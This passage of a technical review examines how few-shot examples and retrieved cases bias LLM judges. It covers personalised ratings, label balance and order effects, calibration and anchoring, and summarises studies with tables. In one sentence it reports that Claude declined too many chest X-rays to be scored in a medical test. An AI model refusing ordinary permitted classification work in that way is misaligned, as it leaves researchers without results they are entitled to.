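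One remedy is to compare the people as well as the texts. *Engineering Serendipity through Recommendations of Items with Atypical Aspects* (Aditya, Bunescu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that recommends restaurants, hotels and hair salons with an unusual feature the user might enjoy, such as an origami table in a restaurant's waiting area. GPT-4, now long out of date, reads a short biography of the user and rates the feature's usefulness to that person as none, low, medium or high.

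The examples are ratings for other users and other places. The system ranks them by the harmonic mean of two cosine similarities:

$$H = \frac{2\, s_{\text{user}}\, s_{\text{feature}}}{s_{\text{user}} + s_{\text{feature}}}$$

Here $s_{\text{user}}$ compares the two biographies and $s_{\text{feature}}$ compares the two features. The harmonic mean is low if either similarity is low. A case with an identical feature (1.0) but a very different user (0.2) scores 0.33, while a case with 0.6 on both scores 0.6. An ordinary average would give both cases 0.6. The four cases with the highest scores go into the prompt.

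The table gives GPT-4's accuracy in per cent, with half credit when it was off by one level.

| Type of place | Zero-shot | Four fixed examples | Four retrieved examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | 66.5 | 67.8 | 67.4 |
| Hotels | 66.5 | 66.5 | 69.5 |
| Hair salons | 71.6 | 75.2 | 76.4 |

Retrieved examples beat fixed ones by three points for hotels, by about one for hair salons and not at all for restaurants. The hair-salon data has only 811 ratings, so the gain there amounts to about ten ratings. The comparison may be slightly unfair to retrieval, because the fixed examples came with step-by-step reasoning, while crowd workers only picked a level for the stored cases. The comparison also lacks a condition in which the system matches features but ignores users, so it is unclear whether matching users helped.

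A more basic limitation is that the users are invented. GPT-4 wrote their biographies around features from real reviews, and crowd workers followed written guidelines to rate how well each feature suited each biography. Two real people who love paper crafts might disagree about an origami table, but under these guidelines the biography largely determines the answer. Matching interests is easier than predicting what Priya thinks of moral advice.

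In *Do LLMs Understand User Preferences?*, Kang, Ni and colleagues (2023) gave three language models up to ten of a user's real ratings of films or books and had them predict the next rating. Adding three worked cases from other users increased the root-mean-square error, which penalises large misses heavily, for every model on both datasets. In five of the six comparisons, however, the models became better at ranking items the user liked above the rest. The models may have learned something about the items from the extra cases but followed the user's own way of using the scale less closely. Predicting the user's average past rating gave a lower error than any model with the extra cases. Kang and colleagues don't describe choosing those cases to resemble the user, which may be why the cases helped so little.

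Other people's cases should matter most when a new user has no history. For such users, *PersonalLLM* (2024) retrieves interactions from similar users. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, 2026) bases its first guess about a new student on earlier students' choices between tutoring answers, then adjusts that guess as the new student makes choices. Both papers simulate their users with models, so their results depend on how similar the simulated users are to one another. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) warns that retrieval may fail for new users because the library has too little relevant data.

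### Cases on which a group has firm views

A judge may also need to predict the ratings of a group. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025) argue in *SPICA* that similar prompts can be poor examples of a group's norms, because two groups can share the same values but differ over which matter most. Suppose a user asks a chatbot, "Should I believe in God?" A search by similarity retrieves a stored question about the pros and cons of religion, whichever group the user belongs to. But members of one group may care little how a chatbot answers that question and feel strongly that it shouldn't give personal advice. For them, a stored question about lying to a friend is a better guide because it also asks for personal advice.

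SPICA's case library has 360 prompts, each with five kinds of reply: a refusal, brief facts, detailed facts, several perspectives and an opinion. Members of each group rated how appropriate the replies were, from 1 to 5. SPICA computes two measures from a group's ratings of each stored prompt. *Stability* is high when members agree with each other, and *contrast* is high when each member rates some replies much higher than others:

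$$\text{stability} = -\frac{1}{mn}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\sum_{p=1}^{n}\left(r_{pj}-\bar r_{j}\right)^2 \qquad \text{contrast} = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{p=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(r_{pj}-\bar r_{p}\right)^2$$

Here $r_{pj}$ is person *p*'s rating of reply *j*, $\bar r_j$ is the average rating of that reply, and $\bar r_p$ is the average of that person's ratings. Suppose two members rate three replies to each question, a refusal, some facts and an opinion. For the question about lying, both give 5, 3 and 1, so stability is 0 (the maximum) and contrast is 2.67. For the question about religion, one gives 5, 3 and 1 and the other gives 3 to everything, so stability is −0.67 and contrast is 1.33. The question about lying is therefore better evidence of what the group cares about.

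SPICA combines the two measures with the similarity between a case's prompt and the new one, using weights fitted separately for each group. Neither measure depends on the new prompt, so cases with firm, shared ratings have an advantage whatever the user asks. These cases are a little like the typical examples that worked best on Bluesky. For the non-religious groups, some of the fitted weights lowered a case's ranking when its prompt was more similar to the new one.

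Chen and colleagues tested SPICA on four groups of Americans, divided by party (Democrat or Republican) and by whether they regularly took part in religious activities. The first test is similar to a judge's task because it uses a group's ratings of the retrieved case to predict its ratings of the new one. In the second test, GPT-4o used the retrieved cases as examples when writing replies to new prompts, which members of the group then rated on a five-point scale. The last column shows how much higher or lower these ratings were than those for replies written without examples.

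| Group | Forecast error: similarity → SPICA | Change in rating: similarity → SPICA |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats, religious | 1.52 → 1.26 | +0.11 → +0.10 |
| Democrats, not religious | 1.64 → 1.48 | +0.13 → +0.05 |
| Republicans, religious | 1.71 → 1.50 | −0.07 → +0.09 |
| Republicans, not religious | 1.53 → 1.44 | −0.11 → +0.05 |

The forecasts improved for every group, but Chen and colleagues had fitted the weights on the same 150 prompts, which favours SPICA. The ratings of the replies are a fairer test. With examples chosen by similarity, Democrats preferred the replies written with examples and Republicans preferred those written without, even though each group's examples carried that group's own ratings. With SPICA, all four groups slightly preferred the replies written with examples.

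These effects are small. SPICA beat similarity-based retrieval by 0.16 points in both Republican groups (p = 0.044 for the non-religious and 0.051 for the religious) and did slightly worse in both Democratic groups. Across all groups, no method was significantly better than another, and the small model Llama 3 8B gained almost nothing. SPICA's prompts showed the group's best-rated and worst-rated replies, whereas the similarity prompts showed only the best, so part of the improvement may come from the bad examples. Chen and colleagues also guaranteed only two ratings per group for each case, so one unusual member could make a group appear divided over a norm it agrees on.

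### What a person's own ratings reveal

If Priya has rated other replies, those ratings are the most direct evidence of her values. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, measured how much such ratings help compared with other facts about a person. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B, a small and now old Google model, on the ratings of half the people in each dataset and tested it on the other half. The model received one of four things about each person:

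- nothing;
- demographic facts;
- up to 32 of the person's past ratings (16 for toxicity);
- a written *value profile*, which Gemini 1.5 Pro inferred from the past ratings.

One such profile lists a high tolerance for offensive language and a focus on intent rather than impact. The table shows the percentage of new ratings that the model predicted correctly.

| What people rated | Nothing | Demographics | Written profile | Past ratings |
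|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political opinions | 52.0 | 61.0 | 60.3 | 62.3 |
| Hate speech | 70.5 | 70.7 | 74.8 | 76.3 |
| Toxicity | 71.8 | 71.6 | 75.7 | 77.0 |

Past ratings did best for hate speech, toxicity and political opinions. Demographic facts were almost useless for the first two. They helped with political opinions mainly because they included political ideology, which alone raised accuracy to 59.2%. Sex, race and income each added half a percentage point or less.

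Accuracy ignores how confident the model was, so Sorensen and colleagues also measured the information that each description of a person provides:

$$I = H(Y \mid X) - H(Y \mid X, R)$$

*X* is the item, *Y* the rating and *R* the description of the rater. *H* is the model's average loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual rating. On hate speech, past ratings reduced the loss from 0.569 to 0.489, which means the model's typical probability for the actual rating rose from about 57% to 61%. The written profile preserved 76% of that information, and eight past ratings provided 87% as much information as 32.

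The researchers fine-tuned the model on other people's cases and put the person's own cases in the prompt. A model that is only prompted may benefit less from these cases. The researchers chose the person's past ratings without regard to their similarity to the new item, so the ratings must have helped largely by showing what the rater is like. Retrieving the person's ratings of similar items might help more, but the experiment didn't test this.

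Past ratings can also show which people are alike. Sorensen and colleagues clustered raters by which of a few profiles best predicted their ratings. On toxicity, two clusters preserved 60% of the information in people's past ratings and predicted new ones better than grouping people by country did. The two clusters differed mainly in sensitivity to toxic language. Four clusters cut across age, sex, race and education. On political opinions, the clusters largely separated liberals from conservatives.

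A few of Priya's ratings might therefore be enough to place her with Maria or with Tom. But this works only if people fall into a few types. On hate speech, sorting raters into two clusters was no better than knowing nothing about the rater, and sorting them into eight preserved 46% of the information.

A written profile has the advantage that Priya could read and correct it. It may need correcting, because the prompt told Gemini it could speculate, and different values can explain the same ratings. Someone who rates insults as harmless may believe in free speech or may just be used to insults. Some people would also rather a company didn't infer their values at all.

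### Scoring attributes separately

Maria and Tom might agree that the reply gives blunt moral advice and disagree only about whether that is good. A judge could use other people's cases for the description and leave the valuation to each user. Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, do this with a method they call few-shot comparative regression:

1. For each attribute, such as complexity or verbosity, retrieve the five most similar cases, making sure that they cover every score level.
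2. Have the judge give a reason and a score from 0 to 1 for each available reply.
3. Choose the reply whose scores are closest to the user's target profile, measured by Euclidean distance.

Suppose reply A scores 0.75 for complexity and 1 for verbosity, and reply B scores 0.25 for both. A user who wants simple, short answers has a target of (0, 0.25). Reply A is √(0.75² + 0.75²), or about 1.06, from that target and reply B is 0.25 from it, so the system picks B. For a user with a target of (1, 1), the distances are reversed and the system picks A. The judge doesn't need to score the replies again for the second user, and both users can see which scores led to the choice.

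Adding examples helped only a little. Adams and colleagues tested models with three and seven billion parameters on two datasets, one scored for moral values such as care and authority and the other for qualities such as helpfulness. With separate scoring, examples raised the share of correct choices, averaged over all possible targets, by 0.4 to 1.9 percentage points, to about 56% at best. Random choice would get about half right. When the models read the user's target and picked a reply directly, examples made almost no difference or made the choices worse. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, benefited much more from separate scoring. On the second dataset, it chose correctly 68.4% of the time with separate scoring and 57.2% when it picked directly.

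The targets were combinations of numbers rather than real people's preferences. Separate scoring also doesn't remove the labellers' values, because someone still had to decide what counts as respect for authority. In the moral dataset, three annotators' judgements are added together, so conflicting ones cancel out. If one annotator thinks a reply upholds authority and another thinks the reply undermines it, the reply can get the same middle score as one that has nothing to do with authority. The judge then learns from these examples to treat disputed replies as neutral.

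### Whose judgements fill the library

Pooling people's ratings can make a majority's standard look neutral in the same way. Suppose 80 of the 100 people who supply a case library agree with Tom about moral advice and 20 agree with Maria. A judge that retrieves ten of their cases will typically see eight ratings of 2 and two of 5. If it always answers 2, it matches every rating from Tom's group and none from Maria's, for 80% agreement overall. If it is scored against the majority's rating instead, it gets 100%, and the results no longer show the disagreement. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* points out that the phrase "human preferences" can hide conflicts of this kind.

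Removing the examples doesn't make a judge neutral either. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared the zero-shot ratings of 23 open-weight models with human ratings of politeness, intimacy and offensiveness. The comparison used the whole spread of ratings in each demographic group, not just the average. The models matched White and college-educated raters best, and matched men and women about equally well. For models trained to follow instructions, the average gap between White and Black raters was 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1, equivalent to moving about 19% of the ratings by one step on the five-point scale.

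Telling a model whose ratings to imitate often made it match them less well. When Occhipinti and colleagues asked the instruction-trained models to answer as a Black rater, their match with Black raters fell by 0.033 on average and by 0.074 on offensiveness. Black raters did find the comments more offensive than the average rater did, but the prompt raised the models' ratings by about one and a half times the real difference. The same models also rated comments as more offensive when asked to answer as a woman, although women's average rating hardly differed from the overall average. These results and those of Sorensen and colleagues are a good reason to collect ratings from the people concerned instead of describing those people to a model.

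*Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) found that models agreed more with majority groups on some datasets and more with minority groups on others. The differences were small, with the probability of agreeing with any one group between 0.46 and 0.55. The paper attributes these differences more to the datasets and the people who labelled them than to a general bias in the models. If that is right, which cases a library contains could matter a great deal, because its examples bring the judgements of one particular pool of raters into the prompt.

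None of these experiments tests that directly by changing the mix of raters in the library and measuring the judge's errors for each group, though SPICA comes closest. When Chen and colleagues pooled the ratings of all four groups, GPT-4o's replies gained 0.05 to 0.11 points over replies without examples, compared with an average gain of 0.07 when SPICA used examples from each group's own ratings. Llama 3 gained 0.06 to 0.20 points with pooled examples, more than with separate ones. Pooling therefore did no obvious harm on average, but Chen and colleagues don't break the pooled results down by group, so it could still have made replies worse for a minority.

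A direct test would give the same judge the same items with several libraries, in which one group supplied, say, 10%, 50% or 90% of the ratings, and compare the judge's verdicts with each group's own ratings. Every library would need the same proportions of high and low ratings. Otherwise, a library with more ratings from a strict group would also contain more low ratings, which might make the judge stricter regardless of who supplied them.

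### When one standard should apply to everyone

Sometimes the aim is a shared standard. Chen and colleagues themselves warn that fitting AI systems to separate groups could deepen social divisions, and argue for balancing common ground with diverse views.

Whether a judge should follow one person's preferences depends mostly on who the verdict affects. If it picks a restaurant, a tutoring style or the length of an answer for Priya, the choice affects mainly her, and there is little reason to give her the majority's preference. But when a forum removes a comment, nobody can read it. Students who sit the same exam are entitled to the same marking standard, and a passenger's complaint about a broken lift shouldn't be treated as less serious because an easygoing member of staff would have rated it lower. On questions of fact, a minority rating may be a mistake, as with some of the conflicts between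 experts.

Some tasks allow both a shared standard and personal ones. A social network can enforce one rule against threats and let each user decide how much swearing to see. It could use a single case library to judge threats and each user's own ratings to filter swearing.

Even where one standard should apply, there is no special reason to let the majority of whoever happened to rate the cases set it. The crowd workers who are cheapest to recruit may differ from the people whose posts the judge will remove. An organisation can choose its raters deliberately, publish the standard they agree on and still report the judge's errors separately for each group. It can also keep the individual ratings, so that a case with four 2s and one 5 can be distinguished from one with five 2s.

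A judge might then send items that are likely to divide people to a human. Sorensen and colleagues tried to predict such disagreement by simulating raters with 100 different value profiles. The predictions were better than chance on two of the three datasets, but they explained less than a fifth of the variation in how often real raters agreed.

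## How the balance of labels in the examples shifts verdicts

A case library filled by strict raters has more low ratings than one filled by lenient raters. The proportions of the different labels among the examples, called their *label balance*, can affect a judge whatever the individual cases are about. If three of the four examples in a prompt are rejections, the judge may lean towards rejecting the next item before its content is taken into account. This leaning is the judge's *label prior*, and it depends partly on the label balance.

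When the examples are retrieved, some leaning towards the more common label is justified, because the labels of similar cases are evidence about the new case. But a judge may also lean that way when the examples have little to do with the new case, or when somebody fixed the proportions of labels in advance, as with the quota of violations in the Bluesky prompts.

### Frequent labels and recent labels

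In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave a 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 four labelled examples and had it classify film reviews as positive or negative. When one label was more common among the examples, the model strongly favoured it, which they called *majority-label bias*. The model also favoured labels near the end of the prompt (*recency bias*), and this could outweigh the majority-label bias. After three positive examples followed by one negative, it classified nearly 90% of the reviews as negative, although half of them were positive.

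A single example can make a model less accurate than no example. On a task with 14 topics, the model's accuracy fell from 36.0% zero-shot to 25.9% with one example, because it often repeated that example's label. Training also biases models towards common words. On the same balanced set of topics, GPT-3 answered "book" eleven times as often as "artist".

Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, tried all 24 orders of the same four examples, two for each label. Some orders gave over 85% accuracy and others about 50%, no better than guessing. Most of the bad orders led the model to give one label far too often. No order suited every model. One that gave 88.7% accuracy with a version of GPT-2 gave 51.6% with a smaller version.

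Min and colleagues gave examples random labels, and their main finding on labels concerns which labels appear in the prompt, not how often each one does. Their evidence on proportions is in an appendix. Random labels lowered one model's performance by 5.0 points when every label was equally likely and by 3.5 points when the labels kept their true proportions. For a second model, the loss shrank from 1.9 to 1.3 points. Later papers overstate the result when they cite it as showing that the proportions of the labels matter more than their correctness.

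### What changed with larger models

Wrong labels in the examples affect the answers of larger models more. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) reversed the labels in the examples. Small models mostly kept to the labels' ordinary meaning, while the largest followed the reversed labels and so scored below chance against the correct ones. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) repeated the test with small models, whose answers matched the reversed labels on about half of the film reviews, about what guessing would give.

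The evidence on label balance is less consistent. *Investigating the Learning Behaviour of In-context Learning* (2023) found that uneven labels had little effect and that a balanced set was not always best. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) tested a family of open-weight models on film reviews and found that larger models and those trained to follow instructions depended less on the majority label.

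*BiasICL* (Xu, Janizek and colleagues, 2025) still found a strong effect in GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, three large commercial models that newer ones have since replaced. The models had to decide whether a skin lesion was malignant or whether a chest X-ray showed a collapsed lung, though Claude declined too many of the X-rays to be included in that task. The share of positive answers rose almost linearly with the share of positive examples. The models may have relied on the proportions more here because they were less sure about medical images than about film reviews, but the experiment doesn't test this.

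Xu and colleagues also varied the label balance within groups of patients. When malignant lesions were more common among the examples for one range of skin tones than for another, the models' predictions for the two groups differed by up to 30 percentage points. A prompt can therefore be balanced overall but unbalanced for a particular group. If the railway's library has mostly low ratings for tourists' complaints and mostly high ratings for commuters', the judge may rate a tourist's complaint too low even when half of the examples in the prompt have high ratings.

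### A judge shown mostly accepting examples

Unlike these studies, which tested classifiers, *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) tested a judge. One model answered questions about short videos. The judge, a small and old Meta model called Llama-3.1-8B, compared each answer with a reference answer and replied "Yes" or "No". The questions came from two datasets, NExT-QA, where the reference answers are often phrases, and MSVD-QA, where they are mostly single words. Two people labelled the answers to 200 questions from each dataset, and Claude Opus 4.7 settled their disagreements to produce the reference labels.

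Ahmad and colleagues changed only the judge's four examples and report that the answers were identical under every prompt. This is a little surprising, because the model that wrote the answers also received those examples. Since the answers were identical, any change in the verdicts must come from the judge.

The table shows results for four sets of examples. A false accept is an answer that the judge accepted and the people rejected, and a false reject is the opposite. The kappas are calculated from the published counts.

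| Dataset | Accepting examples | Judge accepts | People accept | False accepts | False rejects | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 1 of 4 | 58.0% | 56.5% | 33 | 30 | 0.357 |
| NExT-QA | 2 of 4 (set A) | 55.5% | 56.5% | 40 | 42 | 0.168 |
| NExT-QA | 2 of 4 (set B) | 55.0% | 56.5% | 33 | 36 | 0.301 |
| NExT-QA | 3 of 4 | 86.0% | 56.5% | 66 | 7 | 0.195 |
| MSVD-QA | 1 of 4 | 64.0% | 63.5% | 31 | 30 | 0.340 |
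| MSVD-QA | 2 of 4 (set A) | 61.5% | 63.5% | 35 | 39 | 0.211 |
| MSVD-QA | 2 of 4 (set B) | 66.0% | 63.5% | 32 | 27 | 0.354 |
| MSVD-QA | 3 of 4 | 83.0% | 63.5% | 52 | 13 | 0.209 |

With three accepting examples on NExT-QA, the judge made 66 false accepts and 7 false rejects in 200 answers, so its acceptance rate was 29.5 points above the people's. On MSVD-QA it was 19.5 points above. Three rejecting examples did not push the judge's rate below the people's. It stayed slightly above, by no more than 1.5 points on either dataset.

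Agreement on individual answers is a separate matter. With three accepting examples on NExT-QA, the judge and the people agreed on 127 answers out of 200, or 0.635. The agreement expected by chance is 0.86 × 0.565 + 0.14 × 0.435 = 0.5468, so

$$\kappa = \frac{0.635 - 0.5468}{1 - 0.5468} \approx 0.195$$

With three rejecting examples, observed agreement was 0.685 and chance agreement was 0.5104, which gives a kappa of about 0.357. Raw agreement was only five points higher than with the accepting examples, but kappa was nearly twice as high. With the accepting examples, the judge passed 94% of the answers that people accepted but rejected only 24% of those that people rejected.

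Judges like this one often score competing AI systems, and the acceptance rate is published as the system's accuracy. Changing the judge's examples could add 20 or 30 points to the published accuracy without any improvement in the system.

### A constant shift towards "Yes"

The judge gives a score to "Yes" and a score to "No" and picks the higher one. Call the difference between the two scores the margin, *m*. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the examples add a term *b* to the "Yes" score, so that the judge accepts an item *x* if

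$$m(x) + b > 0$$

In their account, the judge already leans towards "Yes". Accepting examples add to this leaning, while rejecting examples must first cancel it.

Whether such a shift has a one-sided effect depends on how the margins are spread. A positive *b* turns rejections into acceptances if their margins lie between −*b* and 0. A negative shift of the same size reverses the acceptances whose margins lie between 0 and *b*. Here are two invented judges with ten items each:

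| Margins | Accepted, no shift | Accepted, *b* = +1 | Accepted, *b* = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3.0, −2.0, −1.2, −0.6, −0.3, 0.2, 0.7, 1.4, 2.0, 3.0 | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| −3.0, −0.8, −0.6, −0.5, −0.3, 1.5, 1.8, 2.0, 2.4, 3.0 | 5 | 9 | 5 |

The first judge reacts equally to positive and negative shifts. The second reacts only to a positive shift, because it has many cases just below the threshold and none just above it.

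The judge on NExT-QA would have to resemble the second one closely. It accepted about 110 answers with balanced examples and 172 with mostly accepting ones. About 62 of its 90 rejections would therefore have to be just below the threshold, while hardly any of its 110 acceptances could be equally close above it. This is possible, but a leaning towards "Yes" doesn't imply it. A judge could also lean towards "Yes" by narrowly accepting many doubtful answers, and rejecting examples would then push many of those below the threshold. Ahmad and colleagues did not record the margins, so they can't tell which pattern their judge has.

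The judge also showed little sign of leniency on NExT-QA, where it accepted slightly fewer answers than people did when given balanced examples. With no examples, it accepted 55% of answers on the full NExT-QA test set and 78% on MSVD-QA. People accepted 56.5% and 63.5% on smaller samples of the two datasets, so the judge seems lenient only on MSVD-QA. Yet the accepting examples had a larger effect on NExT-QA.

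A constant shift can't be the whole explanation. Such a shift wouldn't change the judge's ranking of the answers, so going from 111 acceptances to 110 would change only one verdict. In the published counts for NExT-QA, the judge accepted 111 answers with one balanced set of examples and 110 with the other, but made 82 errors with the first and 69 with the second. At least 13 verdicts must therefore differ. Something other than the proportion of labels, most likely the content of the examples, changed how the judge compared answers.

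### Other possible causes

The content of the examples may also explain part of the jump in acceptances. Ahmad and colleagues used only one set of examples for each skew, and the same sets for both datasets. They also instructed the judge to accept some answers that match the reference only indirectly. If an example showed a very loose match being accepted, the judge may have reasonably inferred a lower standard from it, rather than becoming biased towards the more frequent label.

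The set with three accepting examples also had a different mix of questions. It had two about the order of events and one about causes, while the other sets in the table had one about order and two about causes. Ahmad and colleagues argue that this can't matter much, because acceptance rates differ by only about nine points between types of question. But they are comparing the questions being judged, which doesn't show how much the types of question in the examples matter.

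The paper's better argument comes from prompts with a single example. Acceptance was 5.1 points higher on NExT-QA and 7.4 points higher on MSVD-QA when that example was an acceptance rather than a rejection, including in a set with the usual mix of questions. But this result rests on two examples of each kind, and on NExT-QA one accepting example led to slightly fewer acceptances than one rejecting example.

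The order of the labels within each set, which the paper doesn't report, could have hidden an effect of the rejecting examples. If the set with three rejections ended with its one acceptance, recency bias may have made the judge more likely to answer "Yes", just as one final negative example outweighed three positive ones in GPT-3. Testing several sets for each proportion, each in several orders, would separate the effect of the proportion from that of the order.

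The direction of the effect probably also depends on the judge. Ahmad and colleagues call the bias "inflation-only", though they limit the claim to the proportions they tested. Class-RAG, Meta's judge of prompts for an image generator, showed the opposite bias, since reversed labels easily made it reject safe prompts but seldom made it accept unsafe ones. The models that Xu and colleagues tested followed the label balance in both directions. The experiment by Ahmad and colleagues is good evidence that a few examples can make a small judge far too lenient, but weaker evidence that examples can't make a judge too strict.

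### Variation between draws of examples

Ahmad and colleagues also found that the acceptance rate varied with the choice of example. They ran the full test sets five times, each time with a different single example. The acceptance rate ranged from 53.1% to 71.2% on NExT-QA, a spread of 18 points, and the spread on MSVD-QA was nearly 14 points. On NExT-QA, the first example alone gave a gain of 16 points over zero-shot, but the average gain over all five was 5.9 points and not statistically significant (p = 0.126). Some of this variation may come from the model that wrote the answers, because it saw the examples too.

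Using four examples made the results steadier, but only with the right mix of labels. On NExT-QA, four of the five sets of examples gave acceptance rates within 4.2 points of each other. Including the fifth set, which had three accepting examples, widened the spread to almost 29 points.

More examples may reduce this variation in stronger models. GPT-4o rated maths answers more consistently as Song and colleagues added examples, even though they drew different examples for almost every item. But Lu and colleagues found that adding examples did not make GPT-2 much less sensitive to their order. *Order Matters* (2025) reports that good examples often give weak results in a bad order, and that no order works everywhere.

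Even when the labels are balanced, the order of the examples also affects the performance of Llama-3.1-8B, the model that Ahmad and colleagues used as a judge. In *Leveraging positional bias of LLM in-context learning*, Szczęsny, Markiewicz and colleagues had it detect sarcasm from the same balanced examples in five arrangements. Its average F1 ranged from 0.706 to 0.778.

Ahmad and colleagues recommend reporting the average and spread of results over at least four draws of examples. Retrieval selects the same nearest cases for an item every time, so repeating it produces no spread to report. Evaluators can instead shuffle the order of the cases, or retrieve from different random halves of the library, and count how many verdicts change.

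### Contextual calibration

Zhao and colleagues proposed a correction called *contextual calibration*. It keeps the examples in the prompt but replaces the new item with something that has no content, such as "N/A". Any preference the model then shows for a label must come from the prompt or from training. The method divides the model's probabilities for real items by this preference:

$$q_y = \frac{p_y / p_y^{\text{cf}}}{\sum_{k} p_k / p_k^{\text{cf}}}$$

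Here $p_y$ is the probability the model gives to label *y* for the real item, $p_y^{\text{cf}}$ is the probability it gives to the same label for the content-free input, and $q_y$ is the corrected probability. The sum runs over all the labels.

In an example from "Calibrate Before Use", GPT-3 was given one negative and one positive film review, followed by "N/A", which it scored as 61.8% positive and 38.2% negative. Suppose it then scores a real review as 58% positive and 42% negative. Without calibration, the verdict is positive. Calibration divides each score by the matching "N/A" score, which gives 0.58/0.618 = 0.94 for positive and 0.42/0.382 = 1.10 for negative. These rescale to 46% and 54%, so the verdict becomes negative. With two labels, the method raises the threshold for "positive" from 50% to 61.8%. This is the same as subtracting a constant from the margin between the labels'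 log probabilities, so it should work well if the examples only add a constant to that margin and less well if they also change how the judge compares answers.

With four examples, calibration raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy at classifying news by topic from 61.0% to 85.9%. On film reviews, where accuracy was already 93.6%, it added less than a percentage point. Lu and colleagues found that calibration improved accuracy but still left large differences in accuracy between different orders of the examples.

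The "N/A" correction has done less well since. In *Beyond Performance*, Reif and Schwartz (2024) tested it on 279 tasks with ten models and found little or no gain. In models trained to follow instructions, the kind people use as judges, it made accuracy more uneven across labels. Their own version estimates the model's leaning from its predictions on the examples instead of on "N/A". With 8 or 16 examples, it left less bias in the Llama 2 models than the other methods.

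Ahmad and colleagues recommend calibration but did not test it. An input without content is hard to find for their judge. An answer of "N/A" is wrong, so the judge should output "No", unless the reference answer is also "N/A", in which case the two match and it should output "Yes". Neither verdict reveals a bias. A safer method is to have people label some ordinary items and choose the threshold that best fits their labels. For one prompt, Zhao and colleagues found that a threshold of 68% instead of 50% gave GPT-3 an accuracy of 94%.

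With retrieval, each item has its own examples, so calibration must estimate the model's leaning again for every prompt, which takes at least one extra call to the model. Calibration can also remove leanings that are justified. If moderators removed nine of the ten nearest posts, the model will probably answer "remove" for "N/A" as well, and dividing by that probability discards some of the evidence that retrieval was meant to supply. Calibration also needs the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

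### Balancing the examples and what it costs

The simpler remedy is to show equal numbers of examples for each label. Ahmad and colleagues think people rarely do this, because they tend to pick good answers as examples, and most of those are labelled as accepted. With balanced examples, their judge's acceptance rate was within 2.5 points of the human judges' rate. But its kappa was between 0.17 and 0.35, so it still disagreed with them on many individual answers.

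Balancing the labels in the examples can help a judge recognise a rare label. Szczęsny and colleagues tested this on posts sorted by emotion, only 9% of which expressed optimism. With equal numbers of examples for each emotion, Llama-3.1-8B's F1 for optimism rose from 0.568 with random examples to between 0.597 and 0.633, depending on the order of the examples. The larger Llama-3.3-70B gained at most 0.018. *Large Language Models as Virtual Survey Respondents* (2025) also recommends strict balance, because the mix of examples greatly affected the accuracy of predictions about how people travel.

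Balanced examples can cause errors when the true labels are uneven. Suppose only 10% of the railway's complaints are serious, and a certain phrase occurs in 60% of the serious complaints and 20% of the others. In 1,000 complaints, it occurs in 60 serious ones and 180 others, so a complaint with this phrase has a 25% chance of being serious. A judge that assumes the balanced examples reflect the true proportions will put the chance at 75%, since the phrase is three times as common in serious complaints. If it relies on the phrase alone, it will flag all 240 complaints as serious, and 180 of those flags will be false alarms.

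Real judges don't apply the proportions this exactly, but the results of Xu and colleagues suggest that some come close. Xu and colleagues therefore advise matching the proportions of labels in the examples to those in the data to be judged, both overall and within each group. In the experiment of Ahmad and colleagues, this would differ little from using equal numbers of each label, because people accepted 56.5% and 63.5% of the answers. The difference would be large on a platform where one post in a hundred breaks the rules.

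The choice also depends on which errors matter more. Many false alarms are tolerable from a judge that screens threats for a human moderator, though not from one that deletes posts by itself, so a balanced or even threat-heavy prompt may suit the screening judge. In both cases, the test items need the same proportions of labels as the posts the judge will classify in use.

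## Earlier scores as anchors

Even when the labels in a prompt are balanced, a single earlier score may shift a judge's rating towards it. Psychologists call this effect anchoring and have long studied it in people. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) described an experiment in which participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number between 0 and 100. They said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group that saw a 10 and 45 in the group that saw a 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

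Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the anchor and adjust too little. If so, people with less time to adjust should stay closer to the anchor, but the four studies in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, with a total of 898 participants, did not confirm this. The effect also seems to depend on how informative the anchor is. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 measured effects, reports a large effect overall but a smaller one, or none, when the anchor is a random number.

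In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) asked six small, old language models the wheel-of-fortune question and variations on it. Higher anchors mostly shifted the models' probabilities towards higher answers. Valencia-Clavijo warns that this doesn't show the models reach their answers the way people do.

### A random score in the judge's history

A judge may see an earlier score when a system writes a draft, has it scored and revises it until the score is high enough. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested whether such a score changes the next rating. They had GPT-5.2 write 20 texts of decent but not exceptional quality, five each for summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual questions. Eight models then rated the texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the threshold for acceptance, under three conditions:

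- *No history*: the judge saw only the task, the text and the criteria.
- *Revision*: the prompt added that the text was a revision.
- *Earlier score*: the prompt also gave an attempt number from 1 to 4 and a "prior score", which the researchers drew at random from between 0 and 3.99.

The texts never changed, so a judge that rated each one independently would give the same average score in all three conditions. Each judge rated each text 100 times per condition at each of four randomness settings. That made 192,000 calls, of which about 185,000 returned a usable score. The table compares ratings made after an earlier score with ratings made with no history.

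| Judge | Change in average rating | Change in acceptance rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
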